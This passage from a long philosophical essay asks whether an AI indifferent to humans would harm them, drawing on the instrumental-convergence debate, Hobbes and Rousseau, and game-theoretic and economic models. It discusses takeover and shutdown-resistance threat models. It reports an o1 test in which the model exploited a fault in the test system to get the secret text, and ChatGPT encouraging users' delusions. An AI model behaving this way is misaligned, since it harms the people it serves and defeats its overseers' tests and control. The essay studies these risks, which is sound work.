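A reader of Gallow's online draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that its models contained no actions comparable to gaining resources. The reader proposed a model with a million time steps, in which an agent can gather resources early and spend them later on controlling the world. For almost any random goal, the agent would then do better by gathering resources first. In the same discussion, Gallow told a commenter that there are more plans that begin by seeking power, which creates a bias towards them, but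 that these plans leave more to chance, which creates a bias against them. He said he had no idea which bias was stronger.

Sia also differs from a truly indifferent agent. Gallow draws the value of each possible world separately from a continuous range, so two worlds almost never have exactly the same value for Sia. She will nearly always care at least slightly whether people live, and is as likely to want them dead as alive. Häggström's Go player values any two worlds equally if it wins the same number of games in both, so it does not care at all whether people live. We therefore cannot directly infer how such a machine would behave from Gallow's results about random desires.

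In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can bring about, where a prospect gives a probability to every possible outcome. He proves that if one position offers every prospect that another does, and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position's range is wider in every direction, as extra money or energy might roughly make it, the agent is practically certain to choose that position.

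Most real choices involve giving something up, though, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank them all and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably do. Suppose a lottery has four possible outcomes, and you can either rule one out, leaving the others a one-in-three chance each, or raise one to a half, leaving the others one in six each. If you would be happy with anything except one disaster, it is better to rule out the disaster. If only one outcome is any good to you, it is better to raise its chance, because that gives you one half rather than one third. Which choice gives you more power therefore depends on your goals.

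Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive when an agent has a real chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about whatever outcome it likes, because nearly any agent would find that tempting. The thesis may have little predictive value in a world like ours, where even the strongest agents cannot get close to absolute power and trying to is dangerous.

Tarsney assumes throughout that the agent maximises expected utility. A common argument for this assumption is that agents that don't would incur sure losses and that training would eliminate them. Tarsney is sceptical of that argument and cites criticisms by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

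An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without making anyone else worse off. He describes friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that they would all accept any toppings one of them proposed. Each has absolute power over the pizza and takes nothing from the others. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way are more likely to clash. Soares describes an extreme case, in which an AI wants the matter and sunlight that people need to stay alive.

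### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's main complaint is that people infer a much stronger claim from a weaker one. Power may be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take the risk from AI seriously, similarly grant that a power-seeking state does not necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

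However, Thorstad explains that he leaves the bank alone because he values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An indifferent agent values none of these for their own sake. Thorstad's example is a good reply to anyone who infers a catastrophe solely because power is useful, but it does not answer Soares's question about what an AI would do without such values.

Thorstad also argues that the results of Turner and his colleagues mostly concern whether an AI would resist being switched off, not whether it would set out to disempower people. He also challenges their method of counting the states an agent can reach. Suppose we replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the agent's environment, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there.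 If they would not, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

Finally, Thorstad denies that shuffling an agent's values shows what it might easily have valued. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If enough other crimes against her are added to the list of options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he could easily have become one, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random. He thinks the same is true of an AI trained in reasonably well-chosen environments.

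Other philosophers question the assumptions behind the thesis. Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that two leading accounts do not support it. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge the idea that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it has not failed to take the means to any goal it has. If they are right, rationality alone would not ensure that an indifferent AI stays indifferent.

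The dispute about what training produces also bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence that AIs that understand morality this well are unlikely to pursue a badly stated goal without regard for the harm it causes.

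In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that understanding has this effect. They point out that ChatGPT seems to know that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly, but has talked such people out of their medication and encouraged their delusions. They add that people who learn how evolution shaped them do not devote their lives to donating to sperm banks.

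Thorstad's conversation shows that a model can explain why giving everyone tumours is wrong, which Yudkowsky and Soares would not dispute. The conversation is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had the power to harm people and something to gain from it. The ChatGPT cases concern behaviour, but they don't show that the model gave its users' interests no weight. A person who flatters a sick friend into stopping treatment may care about the friend but care more about being liked.

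## Harm from fear: Hobbes and Rousseau on people without morality

An agent that wants nothing from another person may still attack that person out of fear. In the seventeenth century, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that fear would lead people to fight one another wherever no government protected them. A century later, the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied that people without a government would mostly leave each other alone. Both thought that people in this *state of nature*, without laws or rulers, would have no idea of justice.

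### Hobbes on distrust

In *De Cive*, which appeared in English in 1651, Hobbes began with the principle that people will distrust and dread each other unless some power keeps them in fear. He thought everyone knew this from experience, but many readers denied it. He answered that their own precautions proved him right. Countries at peace wall their towns and guard their borders. Travellers carry swords, and householders lock their doors against their neighbours and their chests against their servants.

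Some critics objected that Hobbes's view implied that human beings are wicked by nature. Hobbes replied that it did not, because even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, "because we cannot distinguish them", the most honest people would still have to suspect others and act first. For example, if villagers know that one of the twenty strangers at the gate is a murderer, but not which one, they have a reason to bar the gate to all twenty.

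Hobbes also denied that the wicked are born that way. Small children cry and hit their parents when they don't get what they ask for, but we do not call them wicked, because they cannot do much harm and cannot yet reason. A wicked man, he wrote, is almost the same as "a childe growne strong and sturdy", someone who has gained the power to hurt people without the reason that should have come with it.

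In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes named three causes of quarrel. *Competition* makes people attack for gain, when two of them want something they cannot both have. *Diffidence*, his word for distrust, makes them attack for safety. *Glory* makes them attack for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Someone who kills a farmer to get his field uses harm as a means, and someone who kills a neighbour out of distrust does pre-emptive harm. Harm done for glory is harder to classify. Hobbes says that people who are slighted hurt the offender to force more respect from him and from anyone watching, so harm is again a means. But he also mentions some who enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, and who conquer more than their safety requires. They come closest to having a hostile inclination, although they enjoy their own power and might enjoy it just as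 much if their victims did not suffer.

Hobbes thought that these conquerors would force even people who would gladly live "within modest bounds" to conquer their neighbours, because they could not survive for long by defence alone. Nobody is strong enough to ignore the danger, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of allies.

For Hobbes, war is a known disposition to fight, so people in this condition might go weeks without fighting. He compared war to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. In the terms used here, he was describing a conditional tendency.

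Hobbes also gave everyone in the state of nature a right to everything, "even to one another's body". In chapter 14 he defines a right as a liberty "to do, or to forbear", whereas a law binds a person to one or the other. A man with this right may therefore kill his neighbour or leave him in peace. The right gives him no motive to attack, so if he does, the motive has to come from competition, distrust or glory. Under Hobbes's first law of nature, everyone must seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it.

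### Rousseau's three supports

In *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1754), Rousseau warned against concluding with Hobbes that because man "has not the slightest idea of goodness, he is naturally evil". He imagined the first human beings as solitary wanderers in a forest, without homes or speech, and said he was reasoning hypothetically, not writing history. He argued that although these people had neither laws nor moral ideas to restrain them, they would do little harm because their passions were calm and they knew nothing of vice.

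His argument has three supports, and they do not all apply to the same agents.

One reason Rousseau's forest-dwellers seldom harm each other is that they want very little. They desire food, sex and rest, and they fear pain and hunger. They have no property to defend and no reputation to protect. If someone hits them, they see it as a misfortune, not an insult to punish, so any revenge is unthinking, like a dog biting a stone thrown at it. Even sexual rivalry is mild, because they do not prefer one partner to another. Rousseau complains that Hobbes gave people in the state of nature many passions that only society produces.

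Rousseau's argument also relies on people being able to walk away. If somebody drives a forest-dweller off one tree, he can find another. A stronger man would struggle to force him to work, Rousseau argues, because he would have to watch his captive constantly and tie him up every night, which is more trouble than gathering his own food. If an unexpected noise made the captor turn his head, the captive would take twenty paces into the forest and the captor would never see him again.

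Rousseau's remaining support is pity, which he describes as an inborn dislike of seeing a creature like oneself suffer. He thinks it comes before reflection and that animals show signs of it, as when horses avoid stepping on a living body. He also thinks reasoning tends to weaken it. In his example, a philosopher who hears a murder under his window can cover his ears and argue with himself a little, while market women separate people who are fighting.

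The forest-dweller's pity counts as a moral restriction because he acts on it. He has no moral ideas, but he is not an indifferent agent. His pity is weak, though, so he behaves like an agent who gives others' welfare a small positive weight. Rousseau says that pity will stop a strong man from robbing a child or a sick old man of food, provided he hopes to find his own somewhere else.

An indifferent agent has no pity, so only calm passions and the freedom to leave could keep it from doing harm. Rousseau's view of such an agent is unclear. He agreed with the satirist Bernard Mandeville that people without pity would be monsters despite their morality. But he was speaking of people in general, most of whom live among rivals and possessions. A pitiless man alone in a rich forest, with few wants and no pride, would still have little reason to attack anyone.

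### Whether Rousseau is fair to Hobbes

Rousseau says Hobbes thought people were evil by nature, which Hobbes had expressly denied. Rousseau also says Hobbes thought man naturally fearless and eager only to attack and fight. That is nearly the opposite of Hobbes's view, in which the typical attacker is frightened.

Rousseau does something similar with Hobbes's comparison to a sturdy child. Hobbes used it to explain why we shouldn't blame anyone for having passions, but Rousseau took it as a description of natural man and replied that nobody can be both sturdy and dependent. He argued that a child hits its mother because it needs her milk, while a grown man in the forest needs nothing from anyone. This is a good point about man in the forest, but it doesn't address Hobbes's claim about blame.

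Still, some of Hobbes's remarks, read on their own, reasonably suggest a hostile inclination, which is how Rousseau read him. In the first chapter of *De Cive*, Hobbes says that everyone in the state of nature has a "will to hurt", and later he mentions a "naturall proclivity" to hurt others, which comes mainly from people thinking too highly of themselves. But he adds that this will to hurt has different causes and is not equally blameworthy in everyone. A vain man wants to hurt others because he thinks himself their superior, and a temperate man because he has to defend himself against the vain one. The temperate man would presumably lose the wish if the danger went away.

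Modern scholars have mostly taken Hobbes's side on this point. Hun Chung argues in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015) that the main cause of conflict in Hobbes is uncertainty, not a selfish psychology. Schaefer and Sohn note in *Unravelling into war* (2021) that Hobbes derives war from competition and distrust before he introduces people who enjoy conquest. In their reading, such people make the war worse, but it can start without them.

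Rousseau's criticism is stronger against Hobbes's picture of life without government. To explain why people would invade each other, Hobbes imagines someone who has planted crops and built a house, and whose neighbours join forces to take everything. That person is already a settled farmer. He has much more to lose than Rousseau's wanderer in the forest, and he cannot take his field with him if he flees.

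### A model of fear

A small model shows how peaceful people can end up attacking each other. Suppose that two strangers meet, and that neither can leave. Striking first costs 2, in effort and risk, and makes the striker safe. Being struck costs 10. Neither can gain anything by winning, and each is indifferent to the other's survival. If the other is hostile with probability *p*, waiting has an expected cost of 10*p*, so it pays to strike first when

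10*p* > 2, that is, when *p* > 0.2.

A sensible person waits if one stranger in ten is hostile, because the expected loss from waiting is 1, but strikes if one in four is hostile, because the expected loss rises to 2.5. In the second case, three-quarters of the population are peaceful and 56 per cent of meetings are between two peaceful strangers, yet they still attack each other.

So far each person has feared only that the other is hostile, but a peaceful person may also strike out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and in a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder meets a burglar downstairs, and either may shoot the other. The burglar may want to shoot. He may also think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the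 householder thinks the burglar wants to, and so on.

If these dangers have probabilities *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, the chance that he shoots would seem to be

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…

Suppose that each probability is 0.1. The first layer of fear alone gives a danger of 0.1, the first two give 0.19, and the first three give 0.271. With the losses above, the householder would shoot only once he considered the third layer.

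Schelling was dissatisfied with this formula because it does not explain where the later probabilities come from, and each is a separate guess. When he built a model in which the two players' expectations depended on each other, the danger did not grow step by step. In his main example, lasting peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some known chance of attacking when he should not, perhaps through madness or by mistake. If that chance is 0.2 for each, both see that peace is still the better choice and keep it. If one player's chance rises above 0.5, the other has a reason to attack first. The player whose chance rose knows this, so both attack.

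Calculating players who know the basic risks therefore either hold back or attack for certain. Schelling assumed that they would choose peace whenever both could see that it was best for both. He admitted that this assumption was questionable when peace was only slightly better than a surprise attack, since one player might then strike to be safe.

Gradual escalation does appear if people act out of nervousness. Suppose that the householder's chance of shooting is 10 per cent plus six-tenths of the burglar's chance, and that the burglar's chance depends on the householder's in the same way. Starting at 10 per cent, the chance climbs to 16, then 19.6, then 21.8, and eventually settles at 25 per cent. By the third step, someone who calmly weighed the costs above would shoot as well. If each person instead added the other's full chance to the initial 10 per cent, the chance would climb to 100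 per cent.

In Schelling's model both players know the basic risks, but strangers in the state of nature have to guess what sort of person they have met. Schaefer and Sohn show how much damage this uncertainty can do. In their game, two people who cooperate get $2 each, and two who grab get $1 each. If only one grabs, he gets $3 and the other gets nothing. People differ in how much they dislike inequality, represented by a number α. A person's satisfaction is their own payoff minus α times the gap between the two players' payoffs. Someone whose α is below ⅓ always grabs, and anyone else cooperates only if the chance that the other will cooperate is at least ½ + 1/(6α).

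Suppose that α is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. One person in six has an α below ⅓ and always grabs, so at most 83 per cent will cooperate. People with an α below 0.5 need a higher chance than that of meeting a cooperator, so they will grab too, which leaves 62.5 per cent. Everyone who is left needs a chance of at least two-thirds, so nobody cooperates. People reach this result by reasoning alone, before anyone has met a grabber.

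Everyone in this example dislikes inequality to some degree, and nobody enjoys coming out ahead. If they could see one another's α, about 69 per cent of pairs could cooperate. The collapse depends on how attitudes are spread, and it would stop partway if more people strongly disliked inequality. Chung's earlier model produced war only under a stronger assumption, either that a substantial number of people want to dominate or that people place an extremely high value on staying alive.

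### When there is another tree

In the fear model, the two strangers could not leave. Suppose now that either can walk away safely at a loss of 0.5. Leaving always loses less than striking, so an indifferent person never strikes. If *p* is above 0.05, he leaves. The option to leave also ends the fear of the other's fear, because a frightened stranger will run away instead of attacking, so nobody needs to strike first.

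The table adds the weight each person gives to the other's survival. On the assumption that a strike kills, a weight of 1 raises the striker's loss from 2 to 3, and a weight of −1 lowers it to 1.

| Weight | Nobody can leave | Leaving costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strikes if *p* > 0.3 | leaves if *p* > 0.05 |
| 0 | strikes if *p* > 0.2 | leaves if *p* > 0.05 |
| −1 | strikes if *p* > 0.1 | leaves if *p* > 0.05 |
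| −5 | always strikes | always strikes |

Of Rousseau's three supports, the freedom to leave has the largest effect. It makes the first three people in the table behave identically, and only the one who strongly hates the other still attacks. Calm passions make *p* smaller, since fewer people have a reason to attack. Pity raises the level of danger at which a trapped person strikes, but only from 0.2 to 0.3 if the weight is 1, so a kind person who is frightened enough still kills.

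Leaving protects people only when they lose little by it. If leaving would mean a loss of 3, because a family would have to abandon its harvest, an indifferent person goes back to striking whenever *p* is above 0.2. Rousseau's history of society follows this pattern. In Part Two of the *Discourse*, people settle in huts, compare themselves with their neighbours and begin to want esteem. They take any slight as an outrage, so their revenge becomes terrible and they grow "bloody and cruel". Later they farm and divide up the land until some can gain only at the expense of others, which leads to "the most horrible state of war".

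Rousseau thus describes a war much like Hobbes's and explains it by two of Hobbes's three causes, competition and glory. But Hobbes thinks this war is the natural condition of people without a government, whereas Rousseau thinks it begins only after a long history of settlement, pride and property. Travellers' reports could not resolve the disagreement. Hobbes cited the peoples of America as living in such a war. Rousseau replied that most known "savage" peoples had already moved far from the original state, and he offered the Caribs as an example of peaceful love without jealousy.

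Hobbes and Rousseau agree that states, which have no ruler over them and cannot move away from their neighbours, are a danger to one another. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. Rousseau thought that a single day of battle between states had caused more murders than whole centuries in the state of nature.

Schelling suggests that people who cannot leave can also reduce their fear of each other by making surprise attacks harder. He found cases in which a player would do better if he were less able to surprise his enemy, because the enemy would then have less to fear from him. Such a player should even pay to improve the enemy's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

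Hobbes and Rousseau together show that people who are mostly not hostile, and even people who have moral restrictions, can do a great deal of killing. We therefore cannot infer from the killing alone that the killers hated their victims or lacked a conscience. Lacking a conscience is also not enough to cause the killing. Competition requires something scarce, glory requires pride, and distrust requires people who can hurt one another. In Rousseau's forest, where food is plentiful, nobody is proud and anyone can leave, even an indifferent man would rarely have a reason to attack.

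Distrust also gives less reason to attack when one side is much stronger. Hobbes's argument starts from the rough equality of human beings, any of whom can kill any other. If the stronger party would lose 1 instead of 10 by being struck, and 2 by striking first, then striking first always leaves it worse off, however hostile the other side is. Soares's fear that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival therefore depends on whether people could still seriously harm the AI. An indifferent agent that nobody can hurt has no reason to kill out of fear, though it may still kill for gain.

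## What restrains an agent that has no moral restriction

A strong party that has nothing to fear from a weaker one may still leave it alone. If it does so out of pity, it has a moral restriction. An indifferent agent has no such restriction, so only what it would lose by harming others, or gain by sparing them, can restrain it.

In the earlier model, such an agent destroys another whenever the gain *g* is greater than the effort *c*. Suppose now that the other is worth *u* to the agent alive, after any upkeep the agent pays. Suppose also that somebody may punish the agent, with probability *p*, by an amount *f*. The agent then destroys the other when

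*g* > *c* + *u* + *p* × *f*.

An agent with no moral restriction can still have reasons not to harm someone. Harm takes effort, and if the agent has no interest in the other person, it gains nothing by harming them. If the other person is useful to the agent, harming them could mean losing that usefulness. The agent may also fear punishment, and if it is unsure who is watching, it will assume some chance of being punished even when nobody is there.

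### Effort and lack of interest

An agent with no moral restriction on harming others is still restrained when harming them would take more effort than it is worth to the agent. A builder with a spade walks around a large anthill, but with a bulldozer he drives through it, even though his feelings about ants haven't changed. Any invention that makes harm easier weakens this restraint.

Lack of interest keeps an agent from harming others as long as they have nothing it can use and are not in its way. A road builder ignores a nest ten metres from his route until he decides to widen the road. This restraint fails when the agent starts to want more or can reach further.

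Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that a superintelligent machine would have to want to spare us, even if it lost very little by doing so. It is a reply to people who expect such machines to leave us alone because the solar system has so much else to offer them. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that share of its energy by leaving a gap for our sunlight. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. He could easily afford to give that away, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

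An easygoing AI might stop after taking a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky replies that companies make more money from AIs that keep trying, so they would go on to build one. He cites a test in which OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a computer that, because of a fault, had not started. The model found another fault in the test system, started a new copy of the computer and made it print the secret text. This is good evidence that training can make a model persist at a set task, but weaker evidence that the same training makes it try to capture all available sunlight.

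### Comparative advantage

An agent has a reason to spare someone who is more useful to it alive than dead, whether or not it cares about them. People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with us often appeal to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two countries that make hot dogs and buns.

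| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours (18 for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns) and Sylvania needs 50 (30 and 20). In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, which gives it a comparative advantage in hot dogs. Suppose Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, and they trade 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Each country then has the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, after 25 hours of work for Freedonia and 45 for Sylvania.

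Trading with Sylvania saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's fields without effort or loss and save two hours by farming them itself, an indifferent Freedonia would seize them. Ricardo's law does not rule this out, because it compares trading only with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* states the law's assumption that each party owns itself and can refuse a bad bargain. A conqueror may take the weaker party's land, its labour or both. Yudkowsky gives the example of America, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the arriving Europeans than the land.

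### What ants could do for us

Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, points out that ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops, look for smoke inside walls and carry glue to tiny cracks, and that we can get almost none of this by force. People often dismiss the idea of trade with a superintelligence by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace thinks they misunderstand why we don't, because they assume that ants have nothing we want or that we could simply take it.

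Grace also estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she guesses that the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh less than that. A colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

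In her view, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. They may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, and even if we couldn't understand most of its thoughts, a message like "go over there and we won't kill you" takes few concepts to understand.

Grace shows that a creature can be very weak without being useless. However, communication may matter a little less than she suggests. Farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400, as she notes, and many species exchange services without any agreement. She also concedes that people may one day be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, since ants can do many things we can't, whereas an AI may eventually do everything we can.

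She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, but this only saves the stronger party the effort of removing the creature, so the offer loses value as killing becomes easier. The creature also needs somewhere to go. An AI that wanted all the sunlight would gain nothing if people moved to another part of the Earth.

### Cows and horses

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in reply to Grace. He considers the objection that humans are much more powerful than cows and have not killed them all. He answers that we keep cows largely because we don't yet know how to turn their parts into anything more useful to us than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows might collapse. Similarly, he expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone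 that needs no payment.

Suppose that a person is worth 5 to an AI alive, and that a machine made from the same matter would be worth 8. If the conversion takes an effort of 4, the AI leaves the person alone, because 8 is less than 5 + 4. If better technology cuts the effort to 2, the AI goes ahead, even though the person is as useful as before.

Being useful to such an agent also protects a group more than it protects each member. A dairy farmer has good reason to keep a herd, but also to send each cow to slaughter when her milk runs low.

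Soares's other example is the horse, which lost its work to engines. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone is paid, so it didn't prevent this. The pay may not cover the cost of staying alive.

*Learning more from horse employment history* illustrates this with a farmer who has one horse and one tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles of haulage, and the tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. The farmer has three acres to plough each day and rents out any spare capacity for haulage. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time for another 10 ton-miles. If haulage pays 20 cents per ton-mile, the horse brings in $2 a day. A farmer who spends $1.50 a day on its upkeep will keep it. If upkeep costs $3, the horse still has a comparative advantage in ploughing,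 but *u* is −1, and an indifferent farmer gets rid of the horse even if he gets nothing for the carcass.

For centuries, new technology left horses with plenty of work. A horse could pull about fifty times as much along a canal as on a road. When railways took over long journeys, they created so much local carting that the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. A 1915 tractor sales booklet still assured farmers that they would always need some horses for the light jobs. But engineers kept improving tractors until the machines could do the light jobs too.

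According to Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, mostly because farmers switched to mechanical power. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on England, where the number of working horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under 2 million by 1924. Clark says all of them could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage "did not pay for their feed". In America, feed was getting cheaper, with the price of hay halving between 1910 and 1930, so the cost of stables and of the farmer's time probably mattered more.

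Farmers did not immediately kill the horses they no longer needed. According to Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that left farms in 1940. By 1956 the share was about 49 per cent, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Many farmers had kept their old animals after buying a tractor, at least partly out of attachment. An indifferent farmer would not have had that reason to keep feeding them.

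The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* estimates that the United States had 6.65 million horses in 2023. This figure covers all horses, so it is not directly comparable with Csorba's count of farm animals. Few of these horses pull anything. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) uses household surveys to estimate that the state has about 93,000 horses. People keep about 43,000 for recreation, 24,000 for racing and 14,000 for competitions, but only about 3,000 for traditional work. The Foundation attributes this partly to "how horses tug at the human heart".

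A tractor cannot replace a horse in a horse race, because the spectators want to see horses. People could stay useful to an AI in the same way only if the AI wanted human beings in particular.

### Fear of punishment

Punishment deters an indifferent agent if the expected loss is at least as large as the net gain. A thief who would gain 8, but lose 100 if caught, holds back when he thinks the chance of being caught is at least 8 per cent.

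Hume considered a case where this fear is absent. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would still require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not apply to them and they would keep their possessions only with our permission. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that this leaves them poorly protected. On her reading of Hume, people can feel for any creature that suffers, but they mostly help those close to them. An indifferent agent would not feel for these creatures at all.

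Weak creatures can still be safe if somebody stronger will punish whoever harms them. A burglar may fear the police although he doesn't fear the child asleep upstairs. This protection lasts until the burglar can defeat, bribe or hide from the police. Being able to hit back can also give others a reason to strike first, as in Hobbes's state of nature.

### Uncertainty about who is watching

A driver slows down for a speed camera box that may be empty because he thinks the chance of being caught is high enough. In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano suggests that something similar might restrain an AI that had already defeated humanity. People would give up a great deal to survive, so they might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had won could not be certain that it wasn't in such a simulation.

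If sparing humanity takes a billionth of the AI's resources and passing the test would gain it a thousandth, it should spare us as long as it thinks the chance of a test is above about one in a million. The restraint disappears if the AI can confirm that nobody is testing it, or if sparing people takes too many resources, as it might in a war with another AI. The restraint also depends on watchers who reward kindness being more likely than watchers who reward ruthlessness.

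Soares finds such reasons for an AI to spare us relatively implausible, although he doesn't rule them out. He accepts that an AI might store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but it would need only the recordings and could still kill the people.

### When the gap in power grows

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay from 2024 that he republished in 2026, that people could still have well-paid work even if AI were better than them at everything. He assumes that computing power will always be limited. If the same computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor would waste $1,000 an hour, so a human who produces only $200 an hour as a doctor would still get the job. In a society that AI had made very rich, that job might also pay well.

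Smith says this is possible but not guaranteed. It depends on a limit that applies only to AI. If AI and people need the same energy and land, the owners of AI could bid up prices until other people could not afford food. He thinks governments would probably prevent this, and he favours limits on data centres.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic. In its simplest model, the economy produces *AL^a^K^b^*, where *A* is technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, *aAL*^*a*−1^*K^b^*. If *a* is 0.6 and AI workers multiply the labour supply by ten while nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 40 per cent of its previous level. Better technology and more factories could more than make up for this for a time. In the long run, technology approaches physical limits while land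 and energy stay scarce, and land that grows food could support computers instead. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labour raised wages again. AI workers that needed less energy than a human would remove that floor on wages. Epoch AI puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

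Epoch AI adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Smith relies on governments that want to keep people alive and are strong enough to control AI and its owners. Both arguments depend on somebody with power caring about people or respecting their property, so they don't suggest that usefulness alone would protect people from an indifferent agent that nobody could control.

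Most of the other restraints would also weaken as such an agent grew stronger. The abilities that let it do people's work would also make people easier to kill and less able to fight back. The best reason for optimism is that sparing people would take so little of a very powerful agent's resources that the slightest reason to do so would be enough. For example, it might be unsure whether it was alone, or still have some small use for people. If it had neither of these reasons, nor the tiny preference for human survival that Christiano thinks likely, it would not give up even a trillionth of its resources to spare them.

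## What an active inclination to harm looks like

In the earlier model of choice, a hostile agent and an indifferent one act differently when they gain nothing by harming someone. Psychologists and economists have set up such situations in the laboratory.

### Malice, spite, cruelty and callousness

Malice is the everyday word for a hostile inclination. Spite is malice that a person will act on even at a loss to himself, as when a man who owes his ex-wife half the price of their car sells it for a dollar. Cruelty, as a motive, is enjoyment of the victim's suffering. A malicious man might be content to hear that his rival had gone bankrupt abroad, but a cruel one would want to see it happen. Psychologists call a lasting taste for cruelty *sadism*.

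Callousness means being unmoved by other people's suffering. A callous landlord evicts a sick tenant who owes rent, but would let him stay if he paid. A malicious landlord would be disappointed by the payment because he wants to harm the tenant.

Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review experiments in which people can destroy each other's earnings, and they write the possible motives as a sum. Let *d* be 1 if a person destroys and 0 if not, and let δ be the damage. The person's satisfaction is then

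own money + *s* + α*d* + βδ*d* + *rd*.

Here *s* is the satisfaction from comparing the two incomes, α is the pleasure of destroying anything at all, β is the pleasure from each unit of damage, and *r* is the wish to retaliate for the other person's unkindness. All four are zero for someone who is callous and cares only about money.

### Four tests

Suppose that a man's neighbour grows prize roses, and that nobody would ever find out who had poisoned them.

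*Paying to harm.* The man gains nothing if the roses die, but he pays a boy £5 to poison them. An indifferent man would have kept the money. We can also use the price to calculate his minimum hostility. If £5 destroys £20 worth of roses, his weight for the neighbour's welfare must be below −0.25 on Levine's scale, or the neighbour's loss would not be worth £5 to him.

Suppose poisoning the roses now costs him nothing and brings him nothing. If he still poisons them, that is weaker evidence of hostility, because an indifferent man might do the same on a whim. Only a regular habit of doing so would suggest hostility.

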